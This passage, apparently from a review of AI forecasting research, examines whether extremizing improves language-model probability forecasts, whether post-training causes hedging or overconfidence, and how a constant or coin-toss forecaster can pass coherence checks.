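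How often questions resolve "yes" also affects whether a model looks underconfident. In late 2024, about twice as many Metaculus questions resolved "no" as "yes". A model that gives too much weight to a starting point of 50% will overestimate the chance of "yes" on such questions. Its low forecasts will look underconfident and its high ones overconfident, as in the first bot contest.

Splitting one question into several yes-or-no questions can have a similar effect. If five candidates are running and exactly one will win, the five probabilities should add up to 100%. Metaculus found that bots' answers to split questions often added up to more than 150%. With five candidates, a total of 150% means an average forecast of 30% for events that happen 20% of the time. The curve shows low forecasts that are too close to 50%, but the model may not have been hedging. It may have considered each candidate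 separately and found reasons each might win.

Halawi and colleagues split multiple-choice questions this way, and Prophet Arena divides its 1,367 events into 72,136 yes-or-no markets. Godzin's bot avoided much of the problem by grouping related questions and answering them together. From 2025, Metaculus asked multiple-choice questions directly, so the probabilities had to add up to 100%.

The quality of a bot's search results can make its forecasts more or less confident. A model that finds little news should stay near the base rate, while wrong or outdated news can make it overconfident. Godzin's bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, while the professionals gave it 72%. The bot had put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot got an excellent score despite this error.

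Timing adds to the problem because news in the last hours can settle a question. Prophet Arena supplies the search results, so a late forecast mostly tests whether those results are up to date. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts from the final three hours.

When researchers test a model on questions whose answers are already known, the model may have learned the answers in training, or a search may return an article updated after the event. Lu checked for such leaks with 130 questions for which the news had been collected on the day each question opened, and found no significant difference in performance. Metaculus's contests avoid the problem by using questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

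A leak can make a model look more accurate, and it can also make a calibrated model look underconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% to 100 events and 80 of them happen. It also gives 80% to another 50 events because of a hint in an article about each result, and all 50 happen. In total, 130 of the 150 events happened, or 87%. The best extremizing factor for these forecasts appears to be about 1.35, but the right factor for new questions without leaks would still be 1.

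## Does extremizing improve language-model forecasts?

Two tests from AIA Labs, a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, had opposite results. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues extremized their system's forecasts by multiplying the log odds by √3, and its Brier score improved. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same factor to forecasts from a different model, and the score got slightly worse. The most likely reason is that the first test extremized a combination of ten forecasts and the second extremized single forecasts, but the tests also differed in other ways.

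### Ten runs, a supervisor and a correction

The AIA Forecaster runs OpenAI's o3 ten times on each question. In each run, the model chooses its own searches, uses the results to decide whether to search again, and gives a probability. The runs can diverge widely, because one may miss a key fact and another may start from the wrong base rate. A supervisor language model looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches for evidence to settle them and proposes a new forecast. The system uses that forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. Finally, the system multiplies the forecast's log odds by √3, the value that Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor approaches as the crowd grows.

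Alur and colleagues measured the steps on 498 ForecastBench questions. A single run scored 0.1182, the average of ten runs 0.1140 and the supervisor's version 0.1125. They then compared several corrections, either fixing the factor at √3 or fitting the correction to past outcomes:

| Correction | Factor fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same set of questions | Fitted to an older set |
|---|---|---|---|
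| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized mean of the log odds | 0.1085 | not tested | not tested |
| Isotonic regression | not applicable | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | not applicable | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, they corrected each question using constants fitted to all the others. Platt scaling fitted to the older set, which Halawi and colleagues had released, still beat the uncorrected average of 0.1140, but by only about half as much as √3 did. A correction learned from one set of questions may therefore help much less on another.

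The first two rows of the table use the same formula, since extremizing is Platt scaling without an added constant. Both use a factor of √3, so they can differ only in the forecast that goes into the formula. The extremized mean starts from the average of the ten runs' log odds.

The Platt scaling row is harder to interpret. Alur and colleagues at one point describe it as a correction to the plain average of the runs, which would mean that extremizing produced the whole improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076. However, 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, including the supervisor, and they say they chose Platt scaling because it let them keep the supervisor's contribution. The row therefore probably includes the supervisor. If so, extremizing improved the score from 0.1125 to 0.1076, and the supervisor accounts for about a quarter of the total improvement.

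The extremized mean is a cleaner test because it uses the ten separate forecasts and so can't include the supervisor. It improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1085, although some of that improvement may come from averaging log odds instead of probabilities. With either method, extremizing improved the score by between 4% and 5%, about as much as Sevilla found for human forecasts on Metaculus.

In hindsight, the best extremizing factor was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for the median of the superforecasters who had answered the same questions, about eight per question. The superforecasters' median thus needed almost exactly the factor of √3 (about 1.73) that Alur and colleagues applied to their system, so an improvement from √3 isn't by itself evidence of a fault peculiar to language models. The higher figure of 2.27 could be such evidence, but the system's ten runs may also have found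 different news, and forecasts based on different evidence need extremizing when combined, even if none of them is hedged.

Random error probably explains little of the need for correction. If it had pulled the mean of the ten runs far toward 50%, the median should have scored noticeably better, but the median scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140.

The correction also affects the comparison with people. The supervisor's uncorrected version (0.1125) trailed the superforecasters' median (0.1110). The correction moved the system slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because correcting only one side would be unfair, Alur and colleagues tried a range of factors on both. Their system at √3 still did better than the superforecasters at the factor that worked best for them.

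### What √3 does to a forecast

Multiplying log odds by √3 moves 60% to 67% and 97% to 99.8%. The table shows how much each change improves the Brier score if the event happens and how much it worsens the score if the event doesn't:

| Original forecast | After correction | Improvement if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Frequency needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.050 | 0.087 | 63% |
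| 70% | 81% | 0.055 | 0.171 | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 0.033 | 0.201 | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.010 | 0.147 | 94% |
| 97% | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.054 | 98.4% |

The break-even frequency is halfway between the old and new forecasts.

At every level in the table, a forecast on the wrong side of 50% loses more than one on the right side gains. The correction fails when too many forecasts are on the wrong side for their stated probability. Averaging ten runs of one model only partly protects against this, because the runs are likely to share some mistakes, such as a wrong base rate.

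The possible improvement is largest near 70% and almost vanishes at 97%. This fits the results of Alur and colleagues, who sorted the forecasts into bins and found that the score improved most for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

### The same factor on GPT-5.1

Yuan and colleagues developed a way to make forecasts on related questions consistent, and compared it with the simpler method of extremizing by √3. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and 1,344 came from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. Each group makes up half of the score, so a market question counts about five and a half times as much as a dataset question.

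The uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1517. Extremizing by √3 worsened this to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417.

Yuan and colleagues describe the extremized forecasts as single runs in one place and as averages in another, but their figures fit only single runs. The model also forecast the opposite of each event, and its two probabilities should add up to 100%. Multiplying log odds by √3 can at most triple the squared gap between the actual total and 100%. The ten-run averages had a squared gap of 0.011, so extremizing them could not have raised it above 0.034, but the extremized forecasts had a squared gap of 0.076.

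The √3 correction made the score slightly worse, by 1.7%. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their own method beat each alternative, but not whether the √3 correction was significantly worse than no correction. Alur and colleagues also report no significance test for the correction on its own.

### Why the results differ

A single run contains random error that averaging several runs would mostly remove, and extremizing can make this error larger. Suppose two runs on the same question give 45% and 55% only because of random error. Multiplying their log-odds by √3 changes the forecasts to 41% and 59%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 17.

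The scores give a rough measure of how noisy the runs were. A single run's expected Brier score is higher than that of an average of infinitely many runs, and the difference equals the variance between runs. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of this difference. In the GPT-5.1 test, averaging improved the score by 0.0100, which implies a variance of 0.011, or a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. For the AIA Forecaster, the improvement of 0.0042 implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. The GPT-5.1 runs were therefore noisier, and Yuan and colleagues extremized them without averaging them first.

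Extremizing by the same factor can improve an average of many forecasts but worsen a single forecast. In the earlier example, invented judges multiply or divide the true odds by 4 at random. Extremizing by √3 worsens a single judge's score from 0.257 to 0.290 but improves the score of the average of many judges from 0.194 to 0.191. The formula that produces √3 likewise gives a factor of 1.62 for ten forecasters and no correction for one.

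If noise makes single-run forecasts less accurate, making them less extreme should help. Yuan and colleagues tried James–Stein shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates toward a common point, and moves noisier ones further. Two versions that pulled forecasts toward the average for a group of related questions improved the score to 0.1503 and 0.1492, but a version using log odds worsened it to 0.1552. Pulling every forecast toward 0% improved the score to 0.1498, which suggests that GPT-5.1 slightly overestimated the chance of "yes". None of these methods pulls forecasts toward 50%, so they don't directly test the reverse of extremizing.

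A direct test of the noise explanation would apply √3 to the ten-run average from GPT-5.1. Setting the two experiments side by side shows the gap:

| Forecast | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| One run, uncorrected | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| One run, extremized by √3 | not reported | 0.1542 |
| Average of ten runs, uncorrected | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Ten runs combined in log odds, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 | not reported |

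The scores can't be compared across columns because the questions differ. Each column also lacks one of the two extremized scores, and the missing score differs between columns. Yuan and colleagues already have ten forecasts for every question, so they could calculate their missing score without running the model again. If extremizing the average by √3 improved its score, noise would be enough to explain the conflicting results. If it made the score worse, the cause would have to be the models, the information they received or the questions.

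The models had different information and instructions. The AIA Forecaster received the market price on the 76 market questions in its set, while Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market websites. They also told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made extremizing more useful. Extremizing still made the forecasts worse, so either the warning had little effect or the noise outweighed it. Alur and colleagues had found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging in their own system.

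Leaked answers could have made extremizing look more useful in the earlier test. Both groups tested their systems on past events, and a search that reveals the outcome makes a calibrated model look underconfident. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Because each question involves many searches, leaks can affect a much larger share of questions. With another model and a different set of questions, leaks in 17% of searches affected 57% of questions.

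Removing the suspect forecasts hardly changed the AIA Forecaster's score before correction (from 0.1159 to 0.1161), but Alur and colleagues don't report whether it changed the best extremizing factor. Yuan and colleagues excluded pages updated after the forecast date as well as those published after it. This should have blocked the most common source of leaks the AIA team found.

### What bot makers report

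Contests on questions whose outcomes are still unknown avoid leaks, and Metaculus has surveyed the people who enter bots in them. Metaculus's evidence on corrections is mixed. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists Platt scaling among its best-supported recommendations, partly because of the 0.016 improvement in bots' Brier scores mentioned earlier. It also cites a system by Phan and colleagues. Correction improved the system's score on 177 past Metaculus questions from 0.0999 to 0.0934, which beat the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had applied the correction to the crowd's forecasts. Halawi informally found that the result did not hold on other questions.

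Thirty-nine bot makers, including 29 prize winners, answered a Metaculus survey after its autumn 2025 contest. Of the winners, 86% combined several forecasts and 38% set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts. Although 38% is a minority, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists such limits among the habits of most winners, along with correcting forecasts afterwards.

The spring 2026 survey included a specific question about extremizing. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports that bots whose makers had extremized their forecasts with code tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. If extremizing made no difference, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about one time in 18. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, so it could expect one or two to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and none remained significant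 after it corrected for this. Setting limits on forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with scores among the autumn winners, but −0.03 in spring.

Prize winners were also overrepresented among the respondents, because they had to complete the survey to collect their money. They made up 62% of the bot makers in the analysis but 28% of those in the contest. The survey recorded whether a maker extremized, but the results don't separate mild extremizing from strong, or extremizing a single run from extremizing an average of several runs. The correlation also can't show whether extremizing lowered the scores or makers of weaker bots were more likely to try it.

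Bot makers reported mixed results with extremizing in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*. One tried it, found it unhelpful or harmful, and removed it. Another dropped a fixed correction halfway through the season because it seemed to distort the original forecasts. A third finished 20th in the autumn with a simple bot that did not extremize, then fell to about 63rd in the spring after adding extremizing, blending with the crowd's forecasts and several other features. This maker had not tested the additions separately, and also blamed a rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when it found too little research. However, one maker found that calibrating the model's answers afterward worked, and another kept extremizing as an adjustable setting and did better than in the autumn. Many makers can't run controlled comparisons, so these accounts are mostly impressions.

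Extremizing is also risky for tournament bots because Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving a forecast from 97% to 99.8% gains about 3 points if the event happens and loses about 250 if it doesn't. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten leading bots averaged between 13 and 19 points per question, so one such error would cancel a leading bot's gains on more than a dozen questions. Extremizing can therefore improve a bot's average Brier score and still lower its place in the tournament.

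## Does safety training cause the hedging?

Extremizing can correct a compressed forecast whatever the cause, but preventing the compression requires knowing the cause. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues hypothesized that their system avoided low probabilities because safety training had taught GPT-4 to hedge. In 2025, Alur and colleagues wrote that RLHF was the likely source of hedging in language models. Neither group compared a model before and after the training it blamed. Researchers who have made such comparisons on other tasks found overconfidence in some cases and shifts toward optimism or pessimism in others. None of them separated the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training.

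### The examples behind the claim

Halawi and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with a forecast of whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the speakership, would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the human crowd put the chance at 1%. The paper's fine-tuned GPT-4 put it at 20%, although articles from that day reported no announcement. The question resolved "no".

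The model would have been hedging if it had estimated a 1% chance and then reported 20%. But in its written reasoning, the chance is only called low, with no number before the final 20%. The reasoning also reads as if the deadline were some way off. For example, it includes the possibility that McCarthy might first want to talk to his family, and it contains no mention that only hours remained. The 20% could therefore be the model's actual estimate, made after losing track of the date.

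The same mistake could explain a wider pattern, in which the system did better than the crowd soon after a question opened but worse near its close. Halawi and colleagues suggest that it kept hedging as the evidence became decisive, but a system that didn't account for the time left would also fall behind the crowd as deadlines approached.

Some of the caution may have come from Halawi and colleagues' own training of the model. The model's reasoning on McCarthy includes a warning not to be "excessively confident in either direction". The prompt for this question did not include an instruction to check for this, but the researchers had trained the model on reasoning that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 wrote in response to longer prompts. In their best prompt, they asked whether the forecast was "excessively confident or not confident enough".

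They also moderated the training examples by taking only forecasts that had beaten the crowd and averaging each one with the crowd's forecast. If the crowd gave 10% to an event that didn't happen and the model gave 2%, the model was trained to answer 6%. The averaging was meant to prevent the overconfidence that comes from keeping only forecasts that turned out well, so its net effect on hedging is unclear.

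Alur and colleagues published two excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. One excerpt answers a question, dated 21 July 2024, about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August. The record had stood for 14 years, from which o3 inferred a better than 99% chance of it surviving any random week. The model then considered that swimmers tend to break records at major meets, and that the pool in Paris was about to open for training. It cut its forecast from 98% to 97%, explicitly to "hedge" against unknowns.

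If the evidence supported 98%, this cut was hedging, but it would add only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. The cut may not have been a mistake, because the 99% figure was for a random week, while the question covered a month that included the Olympic swimming events.

The other question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the same month. The model put the historical base rate at about 61%, started from 62% and settled on 60%, citing thin summer trading and the risk that interest rates would stay high. The index rose. Alur and colleagues present the 60% as hedging, but if such an index rises in 61% of months, 60% is almost right, and one rise doesn't show otherwise. At that rate, answering 85% would have worsened the expected score by about 0.058.

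Alur and colleagues describe an effect that lowers a forecast from 85% to 60%, which would take an extremizing factor of 4.3 to reverse. The cuts in their two examples are much smaller, and reversing them would take factors of only 1.2 (from 60% back to 62%) and 1.1 (from 97% back to 98%). The factor that worked best for their whole system was 2.27. If the examples are typical, most of that correction is for something other than these last-minute cuts, such as the combining of ten runs.

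### What training rewards

Before post-training, a model learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Training scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so if "yes" follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time, the model gets the best average score by giving "yes" a probability of 70%.

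Reinforcement learning rewards the answers a model produces, which can destroy the match between the model's probabilities and how often each answer is correct. Suppose a model earns one point for each correct answer, and "yes" is correct 70% of the time. If it answers "yes" at random 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, it is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answers "yes". Training therefore pushes the probability of answering "yes" toward 100%.

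The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) documents a loss of calibration that fits this account. Using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the answers A, B, C and D with how often that answer was correct. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. After post-training, accuracy rose less steeply with probability than perfect calibration requires, which indicates overconfidence. OpenAI introduces the result by warning that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong".

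The comparison included all four answers to each question, so the overconfidence isn't just a result of looking at the model's top answer. But it measured the model's probability of producing each answer's letter, while a forecasting system uses a number that the model writes out. A model can have a 99% probability of writing "60%". Post-training could therefore make the model's probabilities for words overconfident and still make its written forecasts too cautious.

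*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The first is the base model, which has had no post-training. The second was trained to imitate example answers, still with a proper scoring rule as the objective. The third also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration, whether or not the preferences concern safety. It also shows that some post-training leaves calibration largely intact. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), post-training with a proper scoring rule as the objective even improved calibration.

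Preference training can push a model's written forecasts toward 50% or away from it, depending on what raters reward. Suppose raters mark a forecast down only if it misses the outcome by more than 70 percentage points. A model that estimates an event's probability at 80% would lose marks one time in five by answering 80%, but never by answering 60%, so training would teach it to hedge. If raters don't know the outcome and prefer answers that sound assured, training would teach it to overstate its confidence.

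Most available evidence suggests that people and training methods favour confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, review research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. They also cite Kalai and colleagues, who argue that most benchmarks reward confident guessing because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who link overconfident output to RLHF that rewards helpfulness.

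These findings suggest overconfidence rather than hedging, but they mostly concern answers to factual questions, not forecasts. People may also trust a confident answer without rating it highly. A benchmark that counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50% gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%, so it does not reward bolder forecasts.

The best support for the safety-training hypothesis comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which acknowledges that RLHF can make models too cautious about harmless requests, refusing them or hedging excessively. For example, an early version of GPT-4 would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to incomplete instructions for the people who rated answers.

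OpenAI trained GPT-4 to avoid this excessive caution. It used the model itself to grade answers, and rewarded it both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. This safety training targeted refusals and evasive prose. It might have affected forecasts as a side effect, but the report contains no evidence that it did.

### Models before and after post-training

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They simulated 100 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. Each model received 60 steps of the growth phase as a bare list of numbers and continued the list ten times. The ten continuations served as its forecast distribution.

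Merrill and colleagues scored these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("will the number be below 1,000?", "below 1,001?" and so on). Lower is better. The table gives average scores 210 steps ahead, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth:

| Size of model | Score before post-training | Score after post-training | Epidemics in which post-training made the score at least ten times worse |
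|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 41% |
| 405 billion | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 63% |

The scores are so large because some continuations kept growing exponentially long after the real epidemic had peaked. After post-training, the smaller model's median score was only 1.2 times as high, and its scores worsened mostly in the worst cases. The larger model's median was 34 times as high. On 100 series with steady linear growth and no crash, post-training worsened the smaller model's average score by 20% and did not change the larger model's.

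In this test, post-trained models committed more strongly to a trend, which is hard to reconcile with general caution. Merrill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gruver and colleagues in which chat versions of Llama 2 forecast time series worse than the base versions. However, they warn that their own comparison doesn't separate RLHF from other kinds of post-training. The instruction-tuned models were also tested without the chat format they were trained to use, although their good results on linear series suggest that this was not the main problem.

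The result may not carry over to yes-or-no questions. A model that predicts a million times too many infections gets a terrible score on the number, but on the question "will infections rise?" it does no worse than a model that predicts slightly too many. In a wider comparison of about 28 models, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models forecast quantities less accurately at long range, but did better when the same forecasts were converted into answers to a yes-or-no question.

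Cautious reasoning is weak evidence of a cautious forecast. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s. It wrote that currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Cho and Koshiyama's comparison is the closest of these to yes-or-no forecasting. They tested eleven base models and their chat versions on 60 short scenarios. For each scenario, a model gave the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately the probability of the bad one. The two should add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% to passing and 40% to failing, the extra 10 points count as optimism. A total below 100% counts as pessimism.

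Post-training shifted all five Qwen models toward pessimism, by 6 to 16 points, and all four Llama models toward optimism, by 15 to 41 points. The only Gemma model shifted 54 points toward optimism, and the only Mistral model shifted 3 points toward pessimism. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama and Qwen differ because Llama's developers gave more weight to helpfulness and Qwen's to truthfulness, but they have not tested this.

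Hedging would move both probabilities toward 50% and so bring their total closer to 100%. For example, halving each probability's distance from 50% would turn 70% and 40% into 60% and 45%, reducing the total from 110% to 105%. In six of the eleven pairs, post-training moved the total further from 100%, so hedging alone can't explain the results. Post-training could still have caused some hedging along with a larger shift toward optimism or pessimism.

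The measure is poorly suited to detecting hedging. A model that answers 80% and 20% gets the same perfect result as one that answers 55% and 45%. Cho and Koshiyama also left out answers of exactly 50%, the most hedged answers possible. The scenarios were invented, so there were no outcomes to show which version was better calibrated.

When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, all 16 post-trained models in Cho and Koshiyama's main test repeated it exactly. So these models don't automatically move every probability toward 50%, though copying a number is much easier than estimating one. In a pilot, Cho and Koshiyama also asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. Six leaned toward caution, by 13 to 69 points. But when asked to rate the importance of the opportunities and risks in the same scenarios, all seven rated the opportunities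 as more important. Models that give cautious advice evidently aren't always cautious in other judgments.

### Other causes that would look the same

A simpler explanation is that the models know less than the people they are compared with. A less informed forecaster can avoid extreme probabilities without hedging. The system that Halawi and colleagues built was close to calibrated, so there was little overall underconfidence for safety training to explain.

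Averaging several runs could explain some of the correction the AIA Forecaster needed, but not the cut from 98% to 97%, which happened within a single run.

A model might also learn caution before any post-training, from the text it was first trained on. People who write forecasts can be guarded, as the Canadian intelligence analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study were. A model trained on such reports could predict their wording very well and still be underconfident about events.

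Halawi's and Yuan's teams mentioned overconfidence in their prompts, which could itself make a model more cautious. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. But a warning about optimism lowers estimates on both sides of 50%, so this drop is not a direct measure of hedging.

Developers may also train models to be even-handed about politics, which could make the models less likely to give one party a 90% chance of winning an election. This would affect political questions most. It can't explain the two examples from Alur and colleagues, which concern swimming and bonds. In the tests by Halawi and colleagues, the system's Brier score was 0.027 worse than the crowd's on politics and 0.030 worse overall, so politics was not a special weakness. However, a gap in Brier scores reflects missing information as well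 as hedging.

Agreeableness could produce something similar. In a discussion of the blog post *are language models good at making predictions*, the commenter gwern pointed out that GPT-4's forecasts in one early study clustered around 60%. Gwern thought the model seemed to have been tuned to be "mealy-mouthed", weakly agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Such a model would overestimate unlikely events, as a model that was only hedging would, but it would also lean toward "yes" when the evidence was evenly balanced.

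### An experiment to separate the causes

The main suspects predict different results, so a single experiment could test them together:

| Suspected cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Underconfidence appears or grows after safety training, while resolution stays about the same |
| Thin evidence | Forecasts are calibrated but have low resolution, and better articles make them more extreme |
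| Averaging | The average of several runs is underconfident, but single runs are not |
| Imitation of cautious writing | The base model is already underconfident |
| Cautious prompts | Removing the warning reduces the underconfidence |
| Political even-handedness | Underconfidence is concentrated in political questions |

The experiment would need a model family with a saved copy from each stage of training, like the three versions of Mistral 7B. Every copy would use the same fixed set of articles to forecast the same events, all later than its training data. The models would have no web search, which could return different evidence to different copies, and no market prices, which they could simply repeat.

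It is hard to get usable forecasts from the base model. In the study by Cho and Koshiyama, the two largest Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model 11% of the time. One solution is to show every copy the same few worked examples before each question. The forecasts in those examples should range from near 0% to near 100%, because a base model is likely to imitate them. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different examples to check that the choice of examples wasn't determining the result.

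Each copy would answer each question many times. Averaging the answers in log odds would limit the compression from random error. All the runs would use the same articles, so the average would not be combining different evidence. If it still needed an extremizing factor above 1, the model would be giving its evidence too little weight or hedging. Comparing the factor and the resolution across stages would show when the problem began.

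Comparing saved copies would still not isolate the effect of safety training, because developers often mix safety examples with other kinds. Researchers could isolate it by taking a copy saved before safety training and training two versions of it, one on the full set of examples and one on the same set with the safety examples replaced by an equal number of harmless requests and helpful answers. If only the first version became underconfident, safety training would be the cause, but if both did, the cause would be some other part of post-training. Repeating the test with and without a warning about overconfidence, and with few or many articles, would test the remaining explanations.

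A test with too few questions can easily miss underconfidence. Suppose a model usually answers 70% or 30% and needs an extremizing factor of 1.5. With 100 questions, the estimated factor would have a standard error of about 0.29, too large to reliably tell 1.5 from 1. With 500 questions, the standard error would be about 0.13, which is small enough.

Model developers already have the copies needed for such comparisons, but they seldom publish even basic calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results from many ability and safety tests, but none included calibration.

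## Can coherence tests catch a forecaster who says nothing?

An experiment like the one above needs questions with known outcomes, and nobody can score a forecast about 2040 yet. Coherence tests avoid the wait by comparing a model's forecasts with one another. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the world can pass every such test, and moving forecasts toward 50% improves results on several common ones.

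### Marking answers that nobody can check

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed coherence tests for AI systems that outperform people, because people can't reliably mark those systems' answers. The tests use questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the test can't show which.

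They tried four checks on GPT-4 and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, that means the two probabilities miss a total of 100% by more than 20 points. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of opposites and 12.5% of paraphrased questions. It also had them on 16% of series that can only move one way over time, such as sports records. The worst result was 58.8%, on a test of Bayes' rule, which requires that

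P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A).

GPT-4 did worst on the Bayes test, which takes no knowledge to pass. Someone who answers 50% to everything would pass it every time, since both sides of the equation would equal 25%. They would also pass the tests of opposites and paraphrases. The test of series asks for quantities, so 50% isn't an answer to it.

Fluri and colleagues warn that a model can pass their checks and still be wrong. Strong systems can also fail them. The chess engine Leela plays far better than any person, but when the researchers rotated or mirrored boards without pawns, which makes no difference to the game, its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 20% of positions.

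### Ten checks and a constant 50%

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten checks on yes-or-no forecasts. The table works out what happens to a forecaster who always says 50%:

| Check | Rule | With 50% everywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 100% = 100% | Pass |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 50% = 50% | Pass |
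| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 50% and 50% | Pass |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 100% | 50% lies between 0% and 50% | Pass |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 50% lies between 50% and 100% | Pass |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 100% = 100% | Pass |
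| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 50% = 25% + 25% | Pass |
| Three-way split | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 50% against 100% | Fail |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 25% against 50% | Fail |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 12.5% against 50% | Fail |

In the three-way split, exactly one of three things must happen: A, B without A, or neither. Giving each a 50% chance makes a total of 150%. The conditional checks fail because a forecaster who gives B a 50% chance if A happens must give A and B together a lower chance than A alone, so the two can't both be 50%.

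Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The forecasts are the opening prices in a market where each purchase raises the price, which keeps the profit finite. If an event has a forecast of p and its opposite a forecast of q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check, and two forecasts of 60% give 0.041.

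On the same measure, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.170 on the three-way split, 0.069 on the conditional check, 0.185 on the double conditional and zero on the other seven, for an average of 0.042. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 0.06, so the constant forecaster would look more coherent overall. GPT-4o mini did better than either, with 0.030 on questions written from news articles. A reader would have to look at the checks one by one to notice that the constant forecaster gives no information.

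### An empty forecaster who passes everything

Paleka and colleagues recognise that always saying 50% passes some checks, but they expect that passing many different ones is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. Logic alone is enough, however. A forecaster can treat every basic question as the toss of its own fair coin and work out all the other probabilities from the coins:

| Question | Forecast |
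|---|---|
| A, or B, or C | 50% each |
| B, if A happens | 50% |
| A and B | 25% |
| B but not A | 25% |
| A or B | 75% |
| A, B and C | 12.5% |

The three-way split now holds, because 50% and 25% add up to 75%. The conditional check holds because half of 50% is 25%, and the double conditional check holds because half of 25% is 12.5%. The other seven checks also hold.

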